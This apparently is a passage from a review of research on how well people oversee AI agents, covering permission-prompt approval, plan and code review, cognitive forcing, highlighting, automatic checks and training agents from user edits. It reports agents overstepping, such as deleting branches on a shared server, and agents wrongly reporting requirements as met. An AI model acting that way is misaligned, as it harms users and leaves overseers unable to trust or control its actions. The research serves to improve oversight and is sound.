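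More skilled Python programmers also repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no such link to repair rates.

### Why a visible failure helps only briefly

An obvious failure might make reviewers more alert. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a program that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between.

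If this result holds up, a reviewer's caution can fade after a single success. But the 11 cases come from only six people, and the sequences contained different programs. The gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each program's difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive. Overall, people caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure as before one.

The catch rate improved more between the first and second halves of the session, rising from 28% to 51%. Between the halves, the researchers showed people how their first three programs had done. People did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in both halves, but in the second half their checks were more often relevant, and they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Some participants also said they had begun to suspect a trap, which few reviewers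 do in ordinary work.

The 39% could be too high for everyday review, because two thirds of the programs were defective and participants learned this halfway through. It could also be too low, because the exercises were short and nobody would use the programs. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks seemed low-stakes.

### Approving single actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Even careful review of the finished code can miss them. For example, an agent could fix a bug correctly but upload a file of passwords to a public website in the process. Many coding agents therefore show the user a permission prompt before running a command.

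Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people review permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

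Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Growing tired of prompts would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, fatigue may not explain the whole decline. For example, testers who approve everything without reading may get through more prompts and so make up a larger share of those who reach the fiftieth.

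An automatic check, in which another AI model decides whether to allow each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). According to Anthropic's figures, testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. The commands the model missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, so a human reviewer behind an automatic check may catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than their overall catch rate suggests.

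The 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but it applies to unusual conditions. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result provides almost no evidence about any individual. The study measured whether people approved a command, not whether they could have corrected it. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in its own product.

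The bias may not all run in one direction. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can look like sensible work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. People may find such a command harder to recognise than the planted ones, though they also have more reason to look when the branches are their own. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic said the check did not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises such review.

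### What approval rates say about attention

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but neither an approval rate nor an edit rate can show it. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless and wanted.

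The 3% refusal rate doesn't measure how much danger people catch either. Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous and users stop 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Of the 300 refusals in every 10,000 prompts, about 7 would then be of dangerous commands. The rest would have other reasons, such as a user changing their mind about the task.

The same caution applies to the plans, because rejecting one takes little effort and may simply be how a user asks for something different. A person who wanted a blue web page can see at once that the plan specifies green, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and attention to detail. The contrast between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with plans, but the participants in He and colleagues' study also engaged with plans, and most of them left the flaws in.

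Many commands run without anyone being asked to approve them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips every permission prompt, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. People who turn prompts off may still supervise the agent, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

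### Why other experiments find higher catch rates

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required.

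How often they blocked an attempt depended on the action. They approved 21% of the attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% of the attempts to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that phone call, so approving it is hardly an oversight failure. Excluding those calls raises the share of attempts blocked to 68%.

Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action rather than a technical command. They also had no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task. Complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for attention. Finally, Yan's participants spent only 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each, so they had no time to grow tired.

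The share of bad actions also differed greatly. In Yan's experiment it was 39%, while the testers met a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. Research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all proposals were unsafe, and people who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe ones. A display that also showed each action's consequences did better. None of these experiments varied the share of bad actions alone, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity. But if a shop's agent gets one refund in 50 wrong, its reviewers are probably in a situation closer to the testers' than to that of Yan's participants.

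### When supervision helped

Supervision helped in an experiment with manipulative websites, which use tricks such as pre-ticking boxes in the company's favour or adding an extra item to the shopping basket. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one trick each. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, and could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

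People who supervised the agent avoided the trick more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two. On a website with a ticked box, for example, 80% of those supervising avoided the trick, compared with 33% of those working alone. On a website that misled visitors into thinking they had to register, 25% of those supervising avoided it, compared with 40% of those working alone. Each of these percentages is based on about 11 people.

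The agent accounts for some of this success. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Those five are the best test of the supervisors' own judgement. On average across them, people avoided the trick 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone, so supervisors do seem to have helped, aided by an agent that stopped at the right moments.

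In Tang and colleagues' experiment, supervisors often avoided a website's trick without noticing it. Many ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Every website in the experiment was manipulative, so this caution worked well, and a supervisor who stopped every task would have had a perfect score.

Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, much as a draft can limit what an editor considers. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and saw that they might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants also had to guess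 the reasons for the agent's actions, which took their attention away from the website.

### What carries over from editing drafts

The errors and agents differed too much across the three kinds of review to rank them by catch rate. Comparing what a reviewer can see and do in each kind is more useful.

| | Plan | Single action | Finished work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer sees | The steps in general terms | One action with its details | The result, and perhaps some tests |
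| What stays hidden | Details the agent fills in later | What earlier steps led up to it | Side effects along the way |
| What the reviewer can do | Edit, accept or reject | Usually only approve or refuse | Edit it, or have the agent correct it |
| Main difficulty in the experiments | Flawed plans looked complete | Harmful actions were rare among many prompts | People ran checks that couldn't reveal the defect |

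As with translations and medical replies, errors survive review when the proposal looks right, such as a tidy plan or code that passes its tests. Reviewers also make some correct proposals worse.

However, finding an error in an agent's work can also take skill at devising tests. A translator can find a mistranslation by comparing the draft with the source text, but someone reviewing a program often has to think of a test that the program might fail. Reading more slowly doesn't help much if the reviewer never thinks to test a charge combined with a refund.

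An edited plan also differs from an edited text because the agent still has to interpret it. A correct edit can therefore lead to a wrong action, and a clumsy edit may do no harm. In He and colleagues' credit card task, the plan lacked a step and people's edits didn't improve it, yet the agent alone still got the right result 78% of the time. Studies therefore need to measure the quality of the edited plan separately from the quality of the outcome.

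The anchoring index doesn't apply to most permission prompts, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse can't move partway from $80 towards $40. The catch rate and the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses still apply. The index is useful when the reviewer can change the amount, as in the shop's refund queue.

Who can catch an error depends on when it arises. In the lamp refund, the agent's plan might have been to look up the order, refund the broken item and write to the customer. A reviewer would be right to approve that plan, because the agent only made its mistake when it filled in $80. Someone who reviews the finished work may find the mistake in the accounts, but by then the customer has the money. Only a reviewer who sees the amount before the payment goes out can prevent the loss, so the shop most needs to seed errors at that stage.

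## Changing the review step so that people catch more

A team can try to raise its catch rate by changing how many decisions reach a reviewer, what the reviewer sees and does for each one, and which cases need a person at all. Researchers have tested some of these changes much better than others. Several changes that helped people resist wrong proposals also made them use correct ones less.

### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

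Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If fatigue caused that decline, fewer prompts should help. The shop could let the agent look up orders and send standard delivery notes without approval, and ask reviewers only about recipients and amounts. The agent could also save up its questions and ask them in a single interruption, as two of the 12 people who tried a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) wanted.

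None of the agent experiments described so far varied only the number of decisions, so the effect of merging decisions on catch rates and needless edits is unknown. Suppose the shop lists 20 refunds on a page with one approve button. If 5% of refunds are wrong, about 64% of pages contain at least one error, which may keep reviewers searching. But one careless click would accept all 20 amounts, and a reviewer who finds one error may not look for a second.

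A larger decision can also leave out the detail that matters. People reject plans far more often than single prompts, but a plan to "refund the broken item" doesn't show the $80. So it seems safer to drop harmless decisions from review than to merge risky ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and adding friction at strategic points, but they don't test either measure.

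### Committing to a judgement before seeing the proposal

Cognitive forcing means designing a step so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient three times in four.

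Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it didn't improve accuracy overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, about 67% of answers were correct with forcing and 72% without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing lowered reliance on correct suggestions. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting. People found the forcing designs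 more complex.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens after people commit to a judgement. In the study, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group gave its own judgement and then saw the AI's assessment, which it could confirm or change. The other group saw the AI's assessment first. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence.

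In that case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But after the first group saw the AI's assessment, only 43% of them gave the right final rating. In the other group, 34% did, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported, like the reviewer who lowers $80 to $60.

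Judging first also had a drawback. When the AI was right, 35% of those who judged alone got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen its assessment.

Experts can make the opposite mistake by ignoring the AI once they have committed to an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results agreed with 65% of its positive flags, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. They took no longer and were about as accurate (90% compared with 91%). After seeing the AI's results, they revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which was 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was right more often than they were, so they missed some useful corrections.

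Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) extended forcing to agents' plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and planted an error in three of the plans. Some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

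People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty results than those who considered what-if questions. But no forcing design did significantly better than the control group in the direct comparisons. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that accurate feedback was less likely with the questions about assumptions than in the control group. That result is hard to interpret because the adjusted model also reverses the direct finding that people did worse on faulty tasks. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. People rated the combination of both kinds of question as most helpful, though it didn't produce the best results.

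Other evidence is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), most research on overreliance used multiple-choice decisions. Those results probably apply better to reviewing a refund amount than to reviewing the wording of a message.

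If the shop uses forcing, it should ask reviewers for something specific, such as the number of broken items and the amount owed, and store that first answer. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit may disappear if reviewers can revise their answer after seeing the agent's figure.

### Highlighting suspect parts

Highlighting is less demanding, because the reviewer sees the whole proposal with the parts most likely to be wrong already marked by the software. The most thorough test is *QE4PE*, by Sarti and colleagues, in which 42 professional translators worked on medical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the machine's drafts in advance to produce one kind of highlight, 24 did the main editing task, and 12 judged the results.

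Each of the 24 editors worked with one of four designs:

- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- highlights from a detector trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights where the translation model itself was uncertain

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. The judges later counted the major errors left in a sample of 148 segments. The unedited drafts had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

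| | No highlights | Earlier translators' changes | Trained detector | Model's uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors edited | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left, Italian | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Translators edited more of the planted errors with every kind of highlight than with none. But the kind that marked every error did no better than the kinds that missed more than a third, so marking an error was not enough to get it fixed. When highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked the place where a negation was missing, two of six translators edited it, compared with three of six who had no highlights.

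The results don't show a consistent benefit when all major errors are counted. Translators who saw highlights based on earlier translators' changes left the fewest errors in Italian but the most in Dutch. Only three translators used each design in each language, so differences between individuals could explain much of this.

Designers also need to know whether people catch the errors that the software doesn't highlight. In one case, a draft contained something that wasn't in the source. All six translators without highlights edited it, but only three of the six whose detector had missed it did. In another case, the detector missed a wrong acronym, and two of the six translators with highlights edited it, compared with one of the six without. These numbers are too small to show whether highlighting some errors makes people more or less likely to catch the rest.

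Dutch translators with highlights changed 7% to 11% of the unmarked text in social media posts, while those without highlights changed 15% to 17% of the same text. In medical abstracts, they changed 5% to 7% with highlights and 8% to 9% without. We would expect this if highlights drew attention away from everything else. But Italian translators with highlights edited more of the unmarked text. In medical abstracts, they changed 5% to 11% of it, compared with 2% without highlights. Italian translators with either automatic kind of highlight also ended up with more major errors than those without highlights, so much of this extra editing may have been needless.

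No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who used highlights were slower on medical texts than they later were without them, some taking twice as long, while the same proportion were faster with highlights on social media posts. Most said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". The shop should use seeded errors to test fields with and without highlights, rather than rely on reviewers' opinions of whether they work.

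### Showing the agent's steps differently

Agents often produce a log of what they did, which can run to many pages. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies of 12 people each to find a better way to show these logs. All three studies used *Magentic-UI*, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, which displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed what it did. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive.

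The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text linked to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met.

| | Flowchart | Linked text | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
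| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time, all answers | 390 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Each design had different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed little besides that process, which can be reasonable even when it contains a wrong price.

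In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence. People judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary log | New design | Effect size (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
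| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The time saving applies only to wrong answers that people recognised. Across all answers, people saved about 12 seconds, an effect of −0.29. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design, so they caught no more errors.

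The new design may have helped people work faster and avoid needless rejections, but it left the catch rate at 54% and made people more confident when they missed a problem. The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A refund screen with a green tick beside "amount matches order" would have the same weakness if the agent that proposed $80 also supplied the tick. A list of assumptions seems more useful, because an entry such as "Assumed that both lamps were broken" gives the reviewer a specific claim to check.

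### Telling reviewers what they missed

Reviewers rarely learn about the errors they let through, since overpaid customers seldom complain. The shop can give immediate feedback on seeded errors because it already knows the right answers. If 3% of proposals are seeded, a reviewer who handles 200 a day will see about six seeded errors. At a catch rate of 40%, they would learn of three or four misses a day. Such regular reminders may matter, given the tentative finding that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

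The evidence that changing the review step helps people catch more is suggestive at best. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more defects after seeing how their first programs had done, but everyone got this feedback, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training reviewers to recognise signs of fatigue, though training alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

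The shop could run a better test by giving feedback to a random half of its reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 390 seeded errors in each half. Five reviewers per group would finish these in 13 working days, though the shop would need more if its reviewers differ widely. The feedback should also include correct amounts that reviewers changed, so that they can't improve their score just by changing more amounts.

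### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The last option is to have software check every proposal and send people only those it flags. Reviewers then see fewer proposals, and a larger share of them contain errors, which should reduce both fatigue and the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. The danger is that nobody sees the errors the software misses.

Having a person review what the check lets through may not catch many of the mistakes it misses, since Anthropic's testers rarely stopped the commands that its automatic check let through. A check is most useful if it fails on different cases from the agent and the reviewer. For refunds, a separate program could recalculate the amount from the order and the customer's message. Asking the agent whether it is sure would be a less independent check.

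*QE4PE* shows how planted errors can make a check look better than it is. The translation model's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors, and the trained detector marked 62% of them. But the two were about equally good at predicting where translators would make changes. One likely reason is that the model gave the planted words a low probability because it hadn't written them, whereas it would give its own mistakes a higher one. The shop should therefore test a check on errors the agent made itself.

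A flag can also anchor the reviewer. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately, the share who reported a finding jumped from 20% when confidence was just under 60% to 48% when it was just over. Such a small difference in confidence can't justify so large a jump. Among radiologists who had diagnosed first, the share rose less, from 25% to 40%. Refund reviewers who know that the software has flagged a case may likewise change a correct amount. To prevent this, the shop can mix flagged cases with a random sample of unflagged ones and hide which cases were flagged.

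### A worked choice for the refund queue

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and gets 50 of the amounts wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In the one-click design, reviewers see every proposal and approve or edit it, which takes 15 seconds. They catch 40% of the wrong amounts and wrongly change 1% of the right ones.

In the check-first design, a separate program flags 80% of the wrong amounts and 10% of the right ones. Reviewers get the 135 flagged cases and a random 50 of the rest, without being told which are which. They see the order and the customer's message, but not the agent's figure, and enter the amount themselves, which takes a minute. They catch 75% of the wrong amounts they see, but because they no longer have the agent's help, they make mistakes in 5% of the cases the agent got right.

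| Per day | One-click | Check-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals that reviewers handle | 1,000 | 185 |
| Reviewer minutes | 250 | 185 |
| Expected surviving errors | 30 | 20 |
| Right amounts that reviewers spoil | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 40 | 27 |

On these assumptions, the shop should choose the check-first design, which saves 65 minutes a day and prevents 13 wrong refunds. The design would no longer be more accurate if the program flagged fewer than about 44% of the wrong amounts, or if reviewers caught fewer than about 44% of the wrong amounts they saw. It would stop saving time if the program flagged more than about 17% of the right amounts. The shop can estimate all three rates in a trial before switching.

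Having reviewers enter every amount themselves would be a poor choice. It would take 1,000 minutes a day and reduce the agent's uncaught errors to about 13, but reviewers would replace about 48 correct amounts with wrong ones, so the shop would pay about 60 wrong refunds. The shop could ask for a second look whenever the reviewer's amount differs from the agent's. That would catch many of the reviewers' mistakes, but if reviewers saw the agent's figure during the second look, they might also abandon some correct answers.

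## Turning edits into training data

A better review step catches more of the agent's errors but doesn't stop the agent from repeating them. Developers can use the corrections in the edit log to train the agent's model or to write guidance for it.

### Three signals from one edit

This time, the reviewer of the lamp refund opens the order and changes $80 to $40. The log now holds the context x (the order and the customer's message), the proposal y ($80) and the final version y′ ($40). *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a record contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately: an example to imitate, a preference pair and a cost.

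An example shows how they differ. The model initially gives $80 a probability of 0.7, $40 a probability of 0.2, and all other amounts a combined 0.1.

Imitation raises the probability of the final version. If π(y′ | x) is the model's probability of producing y′ in context x, training maximises the average over the log of

log π(y′ | x)

For this refund, the value is log 0.2 = −1.61. If training raises the probability of $40 to 0.6, the value rises to −0.51. The formula doesn't include the proposal y, so it doesn't identify $80 as the mistake.

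A preference pair uses both versions and treats y′ as better than y. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, π_ref. It maximises

log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ is 0.5. If training raises the probability of $40 to 0.6 and lowers that of $80 to 0.3, the ratios become 3 and 3/7, and with β = 1, σ rises to 0.875.

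But σ depends only on the probabilities of the two amounts relative to each other. If training instead lowers the probability of $40 to 0.1 and that of $80 to 0.05, σ is again 0.875, even though the model now proposes some other amount 85% of the time.

The cost is the edit distance between y and y′. Developers first fit a cost model f(x, y) that predicts how much editing a proposal will need. They then train the agent to minimise the average, over its own proposals, of

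f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(−cost/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $40 has an edit cost of 0 and every other amount has an edit cost of 1, the probability of $40 is 0.65 when β = 0.5 and 0.93 when β = 0.25.

This signal has the same flaws as edit distance. Since rewording a message takes more edits than correcting an amount, training on the raw number of edits would favour a kind message with the wrong amount over a curt message with the right one. The shop would have to give the amount a much larger weight.

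When a reviewer approves a proposal without changes, the result is an example to imitate and an edit penalty of zero, but no preference pair, because the proposed and final versions are the same. Approvals usually make up most of a log, so the reliability of the examples and penalties depends heavily on whether reviewers checked what they approved.

### Learning a written preference

A shop can learn from edits without retraining a model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework in which a language model writes a description of what a user seems to want, and the agent uses it in later prompts. This avoids retraining a model for every user, which would be expensive and could undo the safety that developers established by testing the original. Users can also read the description and correct it.

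CIPHER is their algorithm for doing this. For each new task:

1. CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks (one or five in the experiments).
2. A language model combines the preferences stored with those tasks into one description.
3. The agent writes a response with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the response, and the edit distance is the cost.
5. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the language model infers a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores it. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

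The threshold matters because a model prompted to explain a very small edit tends to infer that the user has no preference, when the agent has just satisfied the user's preference.

One edit can have several explanations. The model might infer "refund only the broken items" or "refund half the order" from the change of $80 to $40. If the next customer orders three $40 lamps and one arrives broken, the first rule gives $40 and the second gives $60. A person who reads the stored rule can at least see that it is wrong, which would be much harder if the rule were encoded in the model's weights.

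Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The documents came from five sources for the summaries and four for the emails. Each source had its own hidden preference, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages or a tweet style with emojis for research abstracts, and the agent wasn't told the source. The table shows the total edit distance for the best version of each method on each task.

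| | Summaries | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, from early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Similar past edits, and the model infers a preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

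CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and nearly three quarters for emails, but its responses still needed over four times as much editing as those of an agent that knew the true preference. Learning a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning none, presumably because a style that suits one kind of document is wrong for others.

However, GPT-4 played the user in these experiments. It first judged whether a response met the hidden preference and edited the response only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added the judging step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every response, even when nothing was wrong, which resembles the needless edits that people make. A simulated user applies the same preference every time and never gets tired. The preferences were also mostly about style, so the experiments can't show whether CIPHER would learn the right rule for refund amounts.

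In a small check, three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers had assigned them, rather than their own. On average, they made 211 edits to CIPHER's summaries and 98 to those of the agent that was given the preference.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes PROSE, a later method meant to make the inferred preferences more precise. The model writes a new draft from its description of the user's preferences, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops those that the user's earlier texts don't support. A rule such as "refund half the order" would probably fail this last check once the log included an order of three lamps.

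On a scale where 0 means ignoring the user's preferences and 100 means knowing them, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. But a version of PROSE without the new steps, which amounts to CIPHER with better prompts, scored 21 points higher than CIPHER, so most of the gain came from the wording of the prompts. Dropping unsupported parts added less than 2 points. Showing the model the user's past texts scored 84 on average, compared with 73 for PROSE, and combining the two scored highest, at 88.

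PROSE also learns from texts the user writes from scratch instead of from edits, because a draft can influence the edited version. In one example, the agent wrongly infers that the user wants questions and answers, and summarises an article about hot dogs in that form. The simulated user, whose real preference is a style for young children, simplifies the language but keeps all four questions. When the same simulated user writes a summary from scratch, it contains no questions, so the edited version looks like evidence for the agent's wrong guess only because the user started from the agent's draft.

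Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also show that edit distance can be a misleading measure of whether the agent has understood a preference. They had a model write two haikus about hot dogs and one ordinary sentence. One haiku was 17 edits from the other haiku but only 16 from the ordinary sentence.

### Which signal to use when corrections are incomplete

If a reviewer lowers the $80 to only $60, imitation teaches the model to propose $60. A preference pair teaches only that $60 is better than $80, which is true.

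*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) introduced coactive learning, in which the user returns a result that is slightly better than the system's but not necessarily the best one. For example, the user might correct part of a machine translation or rent a different film from the one the system recommended. The average shortfall from the best result is then guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the upper limit on the shortfall. But this guarantee requires the user to keep improving the results. If reviewers leave a proposed $60 unchanged even though $40 would be better, no training pair will show that a lower amount is preferable.

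Misra and colleagues work out what each of the three signals can guarantee. They assume that people are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse, by the same ratio that an ideal model would give the better response over the worse one. For example, if the ideal model proposes $40 nine times as often as $80, reviewers are nine times as likely to change $80 to $40 as $40 to $80.

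They also assume that the reviewer produces the best response with probability at least γ, whatever the proposal. For refund amounts, γ is like a catch rate that counts only full corrections, measured on the proposal where that rate is lowest. If D is the distance between the starting model and the ideal one, the reviewers' final versions are at most (1 − γ) × D from the ideal. With D = 0.7 and γ = 0.4, for example, editing reduces the distance to 0.42 or less.

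| Signal | What enough data can achieve | When it does best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | The guarantee leaves an error that depends on (1 − γ) and D, however large the log | Reviewers usually make full corrections, or the agent is already close to ideal |
| Preference pairs | As small an error as desired, if people edit as assumed | The logged pairs cover the kinds of response the trained model might give |
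| Cost | As small an error as desired, with no assumption about how people choose their edits | The cost is simple to predict, and the starting model already gives good responses fairly often |

With imitation, some error remains because the model learns to copy what reviewers produce, including their incomplete corrections. For all three signals, it takes about four times as many edits to halve the error that more data can remove.

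Misra and colleagues then tested imitation and DPO on Gao and colleagues' two tasks, again with language models as users. A "strong" user edited each response to fit every part of the hidden preference, while a "weak" user edited it to fit only some parts each time. They collected 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each kind of user, trained a small model on them, and tested it on 200 new cases with the strong user. They left out the cost-based method because the version in their proof is impractical to compute.

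They also tried two combinations. Early ensembling trains one model on the imitation and preference objectives together. Late ensembling trains several models separately and chooses among them during use, picking the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α√(log t / N)

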